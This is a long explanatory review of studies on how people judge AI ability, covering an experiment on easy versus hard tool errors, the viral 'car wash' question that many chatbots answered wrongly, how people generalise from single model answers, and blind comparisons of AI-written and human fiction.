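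As the researchers had predicted, mean bids fell as people saw more errors, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They had also predicted that easy errors would lower bids more than hard ones, but the mean bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard errors, a difference of about 1 cent before rounding. The p-value was 0.161, so if difficulty had no effect, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur about 16% of the time. The gap did not grow with more errors. It was about 2 cents after one error and 1 cent after three or five.

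The next table compares the bids with those a risk-neutral person would make if they expected the success rate from the demonstration to continue. The last column gives the chance of success at which the actual mean bid would have been correct.

| Errors in ten | Success rate in the demonstration | Risk-neutral bid | Actual mean bid | Chance of success implied by the actual bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
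| 1 | 90% | 45 cents | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 35 cents | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 25 cents | 21 cents | 42% |

Participants bid too little by this standard, especially for the best version of the tool, but they may not have underestimated it. The demonstration used someone else's prompts, and a person could trust the tool and still doubt their own ability to write a good prompt. (When the researchers asked how hard each task looked, one possible answer was that the tool could do it but the participant could not work out the prompt.) Some people may also have disliked the gamble, or thought the likely winnings too small for the effort. To tell whether they really bid too little, one would have to compare their bids with how often their own prompts succeeded.

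People's bids also changed little with the tool's record. Going from one error to five, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 50%, should lower a risk-neutral bid by 20 cents, but actual bids fell by about 6 cents. Since such a large difference changed bids so little, subtler differences were unlikely to change them much.

### Hints of an effect

Participants also answered questions before and after the experiment about how useful they expected AI to be, such as whether it makes them more productive. These expectations did fall more after easy errors than after hard ones, as the researchers had predicted, by 0.09 points on the survey scale (p = 0.036).

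Easy errors may therefore have changed what people thought of AI without changing what they would pay to use it. But the evidence for that contrast is thin. The p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would put the survey result at about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Both measures differed in the same direction, and only the survey result happened to fall just within the threshold on a one-sided test. The survey questions were also about AI in general, and people could think less of this tool without changing their view of AI as a whole.

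One preregistered test supports the hypothesis less than its result suggests. Three easy errors reduced bids at least as much as five hard ones, within a margin of 5 cents. But two additional errors reduced bids by only 2 or 3 cents on average, so the test could have succeeded even if easy and hard errors had exactly the same effect. The corresponding test, of one easy error against three hard ones, narrowly failed.

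Anthis and colleagues then compared participants by how often they said they read or watched anything about AI, from films to research papers. Among those who rarely or never did, people who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than people who had seen five hard ones. The group that saw easy errors also bid 9 cents less than regular consumers of AI content who had seen the same five errors. The researchers suggest that people who know little about AI have weaker expectations of it, so an odd pattern of errors affects them more.

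That is plausible, but the comparison was exploratory and one of dozens, though the researchers corrected for that. The result is also surprisingly precise. The 9-cent gap has a standard error of about 1 cent, roughly the same as in the main comparison between easy and hard errors, even though that comparison had nearly 290 people on each side and this one divides a single condition of about 96 people into smaller groups. The analysis may have treated each person's eight bids as independent, which would help explain the small standard error but make the evidence look stronger than it is. A new experiment that deliberately recruits people with little exposure to AI would be a much better test.

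### Alignment and clarity

The researchers had expected easy errors to lower bids by making the tool seem unpredictable. Someone who sees it draw a seven-box diagram correctly and then fail on three boxes in a line may feel unable to guess what it will do next. A risk-averse person would then bid less, even after seeing the same number of errors as everyone else.

To explain why this didn't happen, Anthis and colleagues distinguish two properties of an AI's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Alignment, used here in a different sense than in AI safety, is how well the pattern matches what the user expected beforehand. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and can't do. Alignment helps with clarity, because a user whose expectations are roughly right needs only a few examples to confirm them. But users can also reach clarity through long experience, or because the pattern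 is easy to see. For example, a calculator excels at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, which is very unlike a person, yet people know what it does and rely on it without hesitation.

In the diagram experiment, errors on easy diagrams did not fit people's expectations, but they were about as understandable as errors on hard ones. All the failures were at one end of a sequence ordered by complexity. A participant could conclude that the tool was bad at simple diagrams and good at complicated ones, which is strange but still useful to know.

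If participants did learn the pattern, average bids were a poor way to detect it. A person who had seen easy errors should bid little for simple sketches and a lot for complicated ones, and a person who had seen hard errors should do the opposite. Two of the eight sketches in the second phase were easier, two were harder and four were in between, so each person's high and low bids would largely cancel out. Both people could have the same average despite making very different decisions. Comparing the bids sketch by sketch would show whether this happened.

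Outside such a simple experiment, people often fail to work out where an AI goes wrong. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), an AI assistant helped people decide whether the blood vessels in short videos were stalled or flowing. Afterwards, 72% of users disagreed or were unsure when asked if they knew what types of errors it made. Most thought it erred equally often on both kinds of vessel, however the researchers had tuned it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that people's understanding of an AI depends on how simple the boundary between its successes and failures is, and on how random the failures are. In the diagram experiment, that boundary was about as simple as possible.

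Anthis and colleagues drew the distinction to explain a result they had already seen, and their experiment did not vary clarity. They propose a follow-up that would, in which the tool's errors could be random or could depend on something few people would notice, such as unusual characters in the labels. Some participants could also be told where the tool fails. The researchers expect a pattern people can't make out to reduce reliance more than one that is merely unexpected. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

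### Why the result may differ from earlier ones

The difference from Papenmeier and colleagues' results is the easiest to explain. Their participants often missed errors on ambiguous sentences, and so reacted less to them. In the diagram experiment, participants saw the intended diagram beside the tool's attempt and then read a summary with the error rate, so errors on hard tasks were hardly more likely to be missed than errors on easy ones.

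The lack of a visible pattern could also help explain why Dreyfuss and Raux found that easy or strange errors lowered people's confidence in the AI more than other errors did. In their maths experiment, people saw the result of one problem before revising their estimate, and in their chatbot experiment, a couple of strange answers gave parents little idea of which questions the AI would get wrong. With so little information, people may rely on a general impression of how able the AI is. People who have seen ten diagrams in order of complexity have more specific evidence to use.

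The difference in difficulty between the easy and hard diagrams was probably small as well. Most adults could copy either a line of three boxes or a seven-box diagram with a fork, though the second would take longer. Participants noticed the difference, since they generally expected the more complex diagrams to need more attempts. But failing to draw three boxes may not seem much sillier than failing to draw seven, at least compared with failing a sum that nearly every adult can do.

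Participants may also have blamed the prompts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. In the diagram experiment, people who had watched a stranger's prompt fail got to write their own. Some may have thought they could easily write a better one, particularly for a diagram of three boxes, and so blamed the stranger more than the tool for failures on easy diagrams.

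The survey showed a difference and the bids did not, but earlier work makes it unlikely that easy errors generally affect beliefs without affecting behaviour. Madhavan's participants disagreed with the aid more often after easy errors, and parents who had seen strange answers were less likely to choose the chatbot. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing the model err changed people's choices by more than their stated loss of confidence could explain, which is the reverse of the pattern here.

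Statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, may matter more than any of these. Anthis and colleagues recruited enough people to have a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 cents, which is nearly as large as the entire drop in bids between people who saw one error and people who saw five. They found a gap of about 1 cent between easy and hard errors, with a standard error of about 1 cent. The data are therefore compatible with anything from easy errors raising bids slightly, compared with hard errors, to lowering them by 3 or 4 cents. Since seeing two more errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, the experiment can't rule out that making errors easy reduces reliance as much as adding two errors does.

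The experiment would probably not have detected an effect of about 5 percentage points, the size Dreyfuss and Raux found for failures in maths. In the diagram task, 5 points would be worth 2.5 cents to a risk-neutral bidder. If bids responded to this as weakly as they did to the number of errors, they would differ by less than 1 cent. To detect that, a repeat would need many more participants or a more sensitive measure, such as asking people to state the tool's chance of success on each sketch before they bid.

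## The car wash question and the public view of AI ability

In the experiments with maths problems and diagrams, researchers chose which AI errors people saw, but online, people mostly see the errors that other users thought worth sharing. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon shared an error that became famous. The AI had been asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.

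The car wash question asks whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that a Mastodon user tried the question on ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. The post then reached the technology forum Hacker News, where it drew more than 900 comments. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took the answer as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, while AI's defenders complained that the question was unclear.

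Four days after the post, Wunderlich published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, on the blog of Opper, which gives developers access to many AI models. Each of the 53 models answered the question ten times. Five were right every time, 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. The five included Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, while much stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were never right. So even in February, a model's answer to this question was a poor guide to its overall ability.

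The question is also harder for people than it looks. Wunderlich arranged for 10,000 people to answer it, and 71.5% chose "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Respondents had only two buttons and no context, and some probably clicked carelessly. But how people judge a model's ability from its answer depends on how hard the task seems to them, so failing a question that looks trivial seems damning even if more than a quarter of people fail it too.

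### Why chatbots answered "walk"

The usual explanation is that the question states the distance but leaves people to work out that the car must come along. Short distances normally favour walking, and that association wins. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this on seven models with public weights, which allowed them to read off the probability of each answer directly. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. For each distance they calculated a score:

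score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, all seven models became less inclined to walk as the distance grew, in much the same way for the car wash as for coffee. The need for the car only lowered the score by a roughly constant amount:

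score for the car wash ≈ score for coffee − constant

In six of the models, the constant was too small to outweigh the effect of a short distance. Their answers switched from walking to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, apparently because its preference for walking was weak to begin with and not because it handled the requirement any better. For coffee 10 metres away, its score was 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of walking. Its constant of 2.5 divides those odds by about 12, which leaves odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of driving to the car wash.

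Li and colleagues also gave 14 models a broader set of 142 everyday questions with unstated requirements. GPT-OSS-120B came last, with 71% correct. Kimi K2.5, which had answered the car wash question correctly five times out of ten in Wunderlich's test, came first with 94%. Someone ranking these two models by the car wash question could easily have put them in the wrong order.

In the distance experiment, the models had to answer without reasoning first, which probably affected the results. The IBM scientist Chris Hay told IBM that the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" mode switched off.

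### One model at 0%, 30% and 100%

Jo studied how much the instructions around the question affect the answer. The first study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), used Sonnet 4.6. Both studies put the car wash 100 metres away and ran 20 trials with each set of instructions.

| Model | Instructions | Share of "drive" answers |
|---|---|---|
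| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Act as an adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Act as an adviser and reason in four steps | 85% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Act as an adviser and reason in four steps | 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | The same four steps inside a job-interview program, first user profile | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | The same four steps inside a job-interview program, second user profile | 30% |

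The four steps were to state the situation, the task, the action and the result. They add no facts about the car, but they make the model write down the purpose of the trip before it recommends anything. In the first study, whenever the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, it then recommended driving. Giving the model only the facts helped much less, even though they included that the car was in the driveway.

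The job-interview program had more than 60 lines of instructions, including one to lead with specifics. Jo thinks these instructions pushed the model into answering before it had reasoned. In one informal trial, the model first answered "Walk", then worked through the four steps, pointed out that the car had to be there and recommended driving. This explanation is plausible, but the long and short instructions differed in many other ways. For example, the long ones told the model to play a job candidate, who would not expect a question about a car wash. Jo also tested only one question on one family of models. With 20 trials, a result of 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 54%.

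However, a gap between 0% and 100% is too large for chance to explain. Sonnet 4.6 could answer the question with good instructions. It was right in all 100 trials of a repeat run with the shorter instructions, and someone who saw it fail inside the interview program would have learned almost nothing about how it would do there. Sonnet 4.5 had much of the ability too. After failing without any instructions, it corrected itself in 95% of trials when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, though that question gives a strong hint.

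The 0% success rate still matters most to ordinary users, even if the model could do better. Most people type a question without adding a reasoning method, and nobody adds a hint about a trap they haven't noticed.

### How later models do

The original question soon stopped being a useful test. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, told IBM that people trying it at home would no longer see the models fail, because the question had been on Reddit and the models had learned it. Models still gave wrong answers to new questions of the same type. In July 2026, Li and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 100 pairs of questions. One question in each pair had a hidden requirement, and the other was the same question with a small edit that removed it. For instance, a person who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk there.

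The pairs reveal when a model gets the right answer by always choosing the cautious option. Opus 4.6 identified every requirement that applied, but it also acted on the requirement in 18% of trials where the edit had removed it. GPT-5.4 scored 92% on the first measure and erred in 31% of trials on the second. The people who checked the questions scored 96% and erred in 10%, but the comparison favors them because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the checkers largely agreed.

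The models remained weakest on requirements like the original one, where an object has to be at the destination. They chose the right action 73% of the time on these, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. They recommended driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) tested slightly newer models on harder questions. Each of its 1,145 questions is a request for help with a plan that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it spotted the problem and declined to go along with the plan only 55% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 46% of the time, and eight of the twelve models scored below 30%. These figures don't show how often the models fail in daily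 use, because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that made a strong model fail. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did best on Li and colleagues' pairs, came tenth of twelve here, so even tests of closely related weaknesses can rank models very differently.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant common sense but that the framing of the task suppresses it. When they asked four of the models about the underlying fact directly, the models answered correctly in over 90% of the failures retested. But the researchers retested only cases in which the model had noticed the problem and helped anyway. Opus 4.6 did this on 13% of the questions and showed no sign of noticing the problem on another 41%. The experiment doesn't show whether it knew the underlying fact in that 41%.

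Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In November, Mollick had the impression that simple errors were no longer the main weakness of such models. That would fit the gains from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in Wu and colleagues' test, but confirming it would require a test with new questions.

### Karpathy's two groups

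In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI work at Tesla, argued that two groups of people had formed opposite views of AI by using different products, and were talking past each other. One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembered the silly mistakes. The other used the latest models in coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which can restructure an entire codebase or find security holes on their own. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarizes his argument.

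One cause of the disagreement is that some people judge AI by old models. Willison (2026), a software developer, points out that people naturally expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the smartest one. At the time, ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, so Willison concluded that it ran on a model two years out of date. Someone unimpressed by voice mode may have judged that model fairly and been wrong only in assuming that the paid products were no better. Their view would have been just as outdated if the old model's answers had been dull instead of silly. Old models can't fully explain the car wash failures, though, since GPT-5.2 and other strong models of the time also failed.

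The other cause Karpathy gives is uneven progress. A program can check whether code runs or a calculation is right, so developers can train models on huge numbers of such tasks and reward the successes. Advice and writing are much harder to score this way. Businesses also pay more for coding, so AI companies concentrate on it. People who ask a current model for everyday advice therefore see it at one of its weaker tasks, while programmers see it at its strongest. Each group may judge the model accurately on its own tasks but misjudge it on the other's, in which case programmers would expect too much of its everyday advice.

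Both causes could operate even if the silliness of a mistake had no effect of its own. Testing for that effect means comparing people who saw a model make silly errors with people who saw the same model make equally serious but reasonable ones. Dreyfuss and Raux did this with the parenting chatbot, and people lost more trust in it after the strange answers. Karpathy's groups can't be compared this way because they use different models for different work, and people who already expect AI to be useful are more likely to pay for it.

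Viral clips also distort people's estimates of AI ability. If people try a question thousands of times and share only the failures, a funny clip will probably appear whether the model fails half the time or once in a thousand. The clip proves that the failure is possible but gives almost no evidence of how common it is.

Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) likewise contrasts power users with doubters, who see AI as glitchy chatbots and viral failures. It also describes a third group, the resisters, who understand AI and want nothing to do with it. People who refuse to use AI therefore don't always underestimate it.

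### Whether people carry a failure over to other subjects

Someone who laughs at a chatbot's answer to the car wash question may or may not conclude that it is bad at coding or maths. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) provides the best evidence on this. It studies the "human generalization function", the rule by which people use a model's answer to one question to judge how well it will do on another.

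In the online survey, participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests, covering subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore used a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses in total.

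They then used BERT to predict how people would react to 10,000 random pairs. On average, the predicted chance that people would revise their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In an example close to the car wash case, a correct answer to a basic question about colour is unlikely to change people's view of whether a model can answer a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to.

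So an everyday failure could well lower someone's expectations for technical work. But the 46% measures how often people change their minds, not by how much, and the example is a prediction from BERT. The survey had no programming tasks, and its participants knew nothing else about the model. A programmer who uses Claude Code every day has far better evidence of its coding ability than a riddle, so the riddle should matter most to people who have never seen a model code.

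Vafa and colleagues also asked which models behave as people expect. They scored each prediction with a formula:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's estimate of the chance that it will. The weight α reflects how harmful a mistake is. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, α is 1, and the person should use the model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right. An α of 99 raises that threshold to 99%. The researchers divided the totals by the highest possible score, so that 1 is perfect, and took people's beliefs from BERT's predictions.

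| Model | Score if people require 50% confidence | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models in the study at the 50% level and the worst at the 99% level, where Alpaca, one of the weakest, came first. At the 99% level (α = 99), right answers hardly count, so the score mostly measures how doubtful people are about the questions a model gets wrong. A capable model usually gets the first question right, which raises people's expectations for the next one, even when the model will get it wrong. For example, after Llama-2 solved an economics problem, people were more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. People see weak models fail more often, so they stay doubtful.

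The reversal in the table is very small. At the 99% level, the scores imply that people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions they failed, differing by only a point or two. The researchers sampled 500 pairs for each model, so part of that gap could be chance. The score also doesn't account for how many questions a model fails. Suppose one model fails 20 questions in 100 and another fails 60, and people expect success on about 60% of each model's failures. They will wrongly trust the first model about 12 times and the second about 36 times. The better model is still safer to use in this example, even though it gets the lower score if people trust its errors slightly more.

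### Expert users and the remaining flaws

The car wash failure mostly affects how people who see little of AI at its best judge it. In 2026, a software engineer argued on an internet forum that people who know AI very well can underestimate it too. The engineer compared them to a teacher who complains most about the best student in the class, because only that student's faults still seem worth correcting. As models improve, the engineer argued, experts spend more time on the remaining flaws, notice the gains less and so expect too little of future models. The engineer's examples were respected colleagues who direct many AI agents at once and still doubt that AI will replace human programmers within ten years.

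This is an opinion based on one person's experience, and it is hard to reconcile with Karpathy's description of professional users as the people most impressed by AI. Both could be right if experts admire what the models do now but expect progress to slow. The colleagues may also have good reasons for their doubts, since people who work with a system all day know which of its failures are serious and hard to catch. A fair test would be to have heavy users predict the next model's results on specific tasks, then check whether those who complain most about flaws guess too low.

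### The case that odd failures matter

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that odd failures reveal something important about AI systems, which work extremely well until they fail, often without warning. In people, skill at one task is a fairly good sign of skill at similar tasks, but in AI it often isn't. The essay cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said the models generalize dramatically worse than people and that there is no easy fix.

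One of Mitchell's examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. All the models they tested did substantially worse when problems included such details. As with the car wash question, a prominent detail led the models to wrong answers.

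Mitchell is equally wary of successes. A model may have seen the test questions in training, or may get the right answer for the wrong reason. In 2018, researchers described a network that classified skin lesions accurately, in part by looking for rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. Li and colleagues' results support this point. GPT-OSS-120B passed the car wash question without treating the need for the car as decisive, and all ten models in the paired test looked better when the researchers counted only the questions with a hidden requirement.

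Mitchell goes further and says that benchmark results rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. That seems too strong as a general rule. Opus 5.5 did very well on Chandra and colleagues' physics problems, and that result stands even if the model makes a silly mistake elsewhere. The problems were unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the solutions.

The car wash answer does count against relying on the same model for something else without checking. Li and colleagues give the example of a nearby pharmacy that can't fill the user's prescription. A model that recommends it because it is close has made the same mistake as in the car wash question, but this time the mistake wastes the user's time, and the user may not notice it until they get there. The car wash answer is a surface flaw for someone choosing a model to do physics, but for someone who wants help with errands,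 it is an example of the work they need the model to do.

### Publishing a profile for each model

If a model's abilities are uneven, people need to know which are strong and which are weak. Morris and colleagues, who devised the jaggedness index, propose publishing profiles of models' jagged capability. The index alone wouldn't be enough, because it measures how uneven a model's abilities are without identifying the strong and weak ones. A model with Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on competition maths and visual puzzles swapped would have the same index but suit very different work.

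A profile could correct the guesses that Vafa and colleagues recorded, since a user could look up a model's arithmetic results instead of inferring them from its performance in economics. But the profile would have to be fairly detailed, because an overall score for common sense would hide the difference between the 73% that Li and colleagues found for objects that have to be at the destination and the 92% or more for other requirements. It would also have to include the testers' instructions, or Sonnet 4.6 could appear in one profile with 0% on the car wash question and in another with 100%.

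## AI fiction judged by trained writers and general readers

Fiction has no correct answer to check against, and its wording is part of the work. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had chatbots and trained writers imitate the same famous authors. Trained writers and general readers then compared the results blind. When the chatbots had only a prompt, trained writers strongly preferred the human prose, while general readers preferred the AI's. After one chatbot received extra training on an author's books, both groups preferred its prose.

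### Imitating 50 authors

The researchers chose 50 authors with distinctive styles, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Junot Díaz. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American programmes that award a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. Three writers imitated each author. Each received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of one further passage, then wrote that passage as the author might have, in up to 450 words. Writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same material as a prompt. The researchers paired each of the writers' 150 passages with an AI passage on the same content.

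The researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a small set of chosen examples. This changes the model itself, while a prompt changes only its input. The researchers bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise what happens in each. Each training example paired a request to write about that content in the author's style with the original passage. Training adjusted the model's internal numbers to make the original passage a more probable response to the request. The researchers excluded the passage that everyone had to imitate from the training material.

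The 28 writers also judged the passages, though never their own work, alongside 516 college graduates from an online panel. For quality, the judges picked the better-written passage of each pair. For style, they also saw the author's original and picked the passage closer to it. Three writers and about 20 graduates judged each pair on each question, for a total of 10,920 judgements.

### How strongly each group preferred the AI text

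| Readers | Question | Odds ratio with prompting | Share choosing AI | Odds ratio after fine-tuning | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

These odds ratios compare the AI text's odds of winning with the human text's, not with an even split. If the AI text wins with probability p, its odds are p ÷ (1 − p) and the human text's odds are the reverse, which gives

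odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))²

To convert 1.87 to a probability, one first takes its square root, about 1.37. Trained readers therefore chose the fine-tuned AI's passage 1.37 times for every time they chose the human one, or 58% of the time (1.37 ÷ 2.37). Chakrabarty and colleagues describe six- to eight-fold preferences for human passages over prompted AI text. However, trained readers judging writing quality chose the human passage about 73% of the time, a little under three times as often as the AI one.

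The evidence that trained readers reversed their preference is much stronger for style than for quality. The 95% confidence interval for the quality odds ratio of 1.87 runs from 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the AI text between 52% and 63% of the time. The estimate is based on 270 judgements of 30 AI passages, one per author. The researchers accounted for each reader judging several pairs, but not for the repeated use of the same AI passages, so the interval is probably too narrow. AI also won more than half of the quality judgements for 28 of the 30 authors, but that figure combines both groups, with seven general readers for every trained one, so it mostly reflects general readers' preferences.

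*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the trained readers' verdicts by majority vote of three. The human text won 82.7% of pairs when the AI was prompted, and the AI text won 62% after the AI was fine-tuned. These percentages are higher than the shares of individual votes because a majority vote exaggerates a preference that each judge already has.

### What trained and general readers look for

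Readers had to explain their choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often praised a passage for being easier to follow. Trained readers wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

In one pair of passages, based on a book by Tony Tulathimutte, a man named Kant emails everyone he knows to say he is gay and finds their mild replies oddly disappointing. GPT-4o, given a prompt, wrote that the following weeks stretched out "like an overcooked spaghetti noodle". All three trained readers chose the human version. Two of them criticized the noodle simile and complained that the AI version's last line explained what the scene had already made clear. All three preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the same human passage. They liked its stronger, funnier voice, which was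 full of internet slang.

General readers hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted passages. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08, compared with 0.41 for trained readers. The 57% who chose the AI text therefore reflect a slight overall lean among readers with very mixed tastes. Some may have read carelessly, although the researchers excluded people who rushed or who used AI to write their explanations.

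Ordinary readers liked AI writing well before this study. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes a study by Porter and Machery in which non-experts rated poems by GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, above those of canonical poets on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Readers may reasonably prefer the smoother text, but someone who took general readers' votes as a measure of literary skill would rate the prompted models much higher than trained writers did.

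### Clichés, detectors and an unexplained remainder

Chakrabarty and colleagues believe fine-tuning won over the trained readers by removing the quirks of AI prose. Part of their evidence comes from Pangram, a program that scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely AI is to have written it. With a cut-off of 0.9, Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the comparisons with prompted text, the odds that trained readers would prefer a passage on quality were about 7.5 times as high for a score of 0 as for a score of 1. General readers were no less likely to prefer passages with high scores.

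This is weak evidence that stylistic tells put trained readers off, because nearly all the human passages scored close to 0 and nearly all the prompted AI passages close to 1, making the score almost a label for who wrote the text. Dividing the odds by 7.5 is also equivalent to the odds ratio of 0.13 in the table, so the analysis mostly repeats the finding that trained readers preferred the human text. The penalty disappeared after fine-tuning, but only about one of the 30 AI passages still scored above the cut-off, which left little to compare.

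The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Here the question was how much of the link between detection scores and trained readers' preferences ran through measurable features of style. The most important was cliché density:

cliché density = words in clichés ÷ total words × 100

A 400-word passage with 20 words in clichés has a cliché density of 5. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each passage, and two of the researchers kept the ones they both accepted.

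With prompting, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the detection effect among trained readers. Adding two other features raised the total to 25.4%, leaving about three-quarters of the effect unexplained by the measured features. Some of the remainder could come from other tells, such as spelling out what a scene means, or from weaknesses that are not tells, such as a dull choice of details. After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for 1.3% of the effect, too small a share to distinguish from zero.

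The paper's abstract attributes the reversal to the removal of such quirks, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. A more direct test would be to edit the clichés out of the prompted passages, or add some to the human ones, and have trained readers choose again.

### Whether fine-tuning uncovered an ability or added one

GPT-4o may already have been able to write good literary prose, but its chatbot habits kept it from doing so. In that case, the clichés in the prompted passages were a surface flaw that hid the model's ability. Or it may have learned to write better from the authors' books, and the prompted passages fairly represented its ability before that training.

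More training material brought no clear benefit, which is one sign that the model already had the ability before fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned on 22 books by Haruki Murakami but only two by Tulathimutte, and across the 30 authors the AI's success was almost unrelated to the amount of text. A model learning to write from scratch should have gained more from a larger collection. But two books may be enough to learn a style. The differences in training were also smaller than the differences in the number of books, because the researchers went through the text only once for four authors with a lot of material, including Murakami, and three times for everyone else.

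Fine-tuning can bring out things a model already contains. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning on one novelist's work revived text by unrelated authors that the models had memorised and later training had suppressed. This finding concerns recall, however, which is different from the ability to write a good new passage.

Other evidence suggests that the model learned something new. Fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text per author as the prompt did. Among trained readers, the AI's share of choices rose by about 45 percentage points on style and 31 on quality, which is consistent with the model having learned a lot about each author. The fine-tuned imitation of Díaz, for instance, reproduced his mixture of Spanish, English and slang. The human writers had only the 20 sample passages and whatever they remembered from their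 own reading.

Before readers saw the fine-tuned model's output, GPT-4o corrected its grammar, spelling, awkward phrasing and logical slips, because fine-tuning sometimes introduces such errors. The human passages apparently weren't corrected in this way, since the one about Kant misspells "fantasizing". Some of the AI's advantage may therefore come from the copy-editing rather than from the fine-tuned model.

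Fine-tuning a model on one author and then testing it on another would help separate the two explanations. If trained readers liked the prose almost as much, most of the improvement in quality would have come from removing the chatbot's habits. If the improvement vanished, it must have depended on training with the second author's books.

Either way, judging GPT-4o by the prompted passages underestimated its capability, because capability includes what a model can do after extra training. Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81, while the same amount of text would cost $25,000 at the writers' rates. The AI costs exclude the human work of turning passages into a book. The clichés are still a real limit for anyone using the ordinary chatbot.

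The best evidence of what the trained writers thought AI could do comes from Chakrabarty and Dhillon's interviews with 21 of them a few weeks later. The writers learned that AI had produced text they had preferred. Some were shocked and had to rethink their beliefs about its creative limits, which suggests that they had underestimated AI.

### Where the AI-like style comes from

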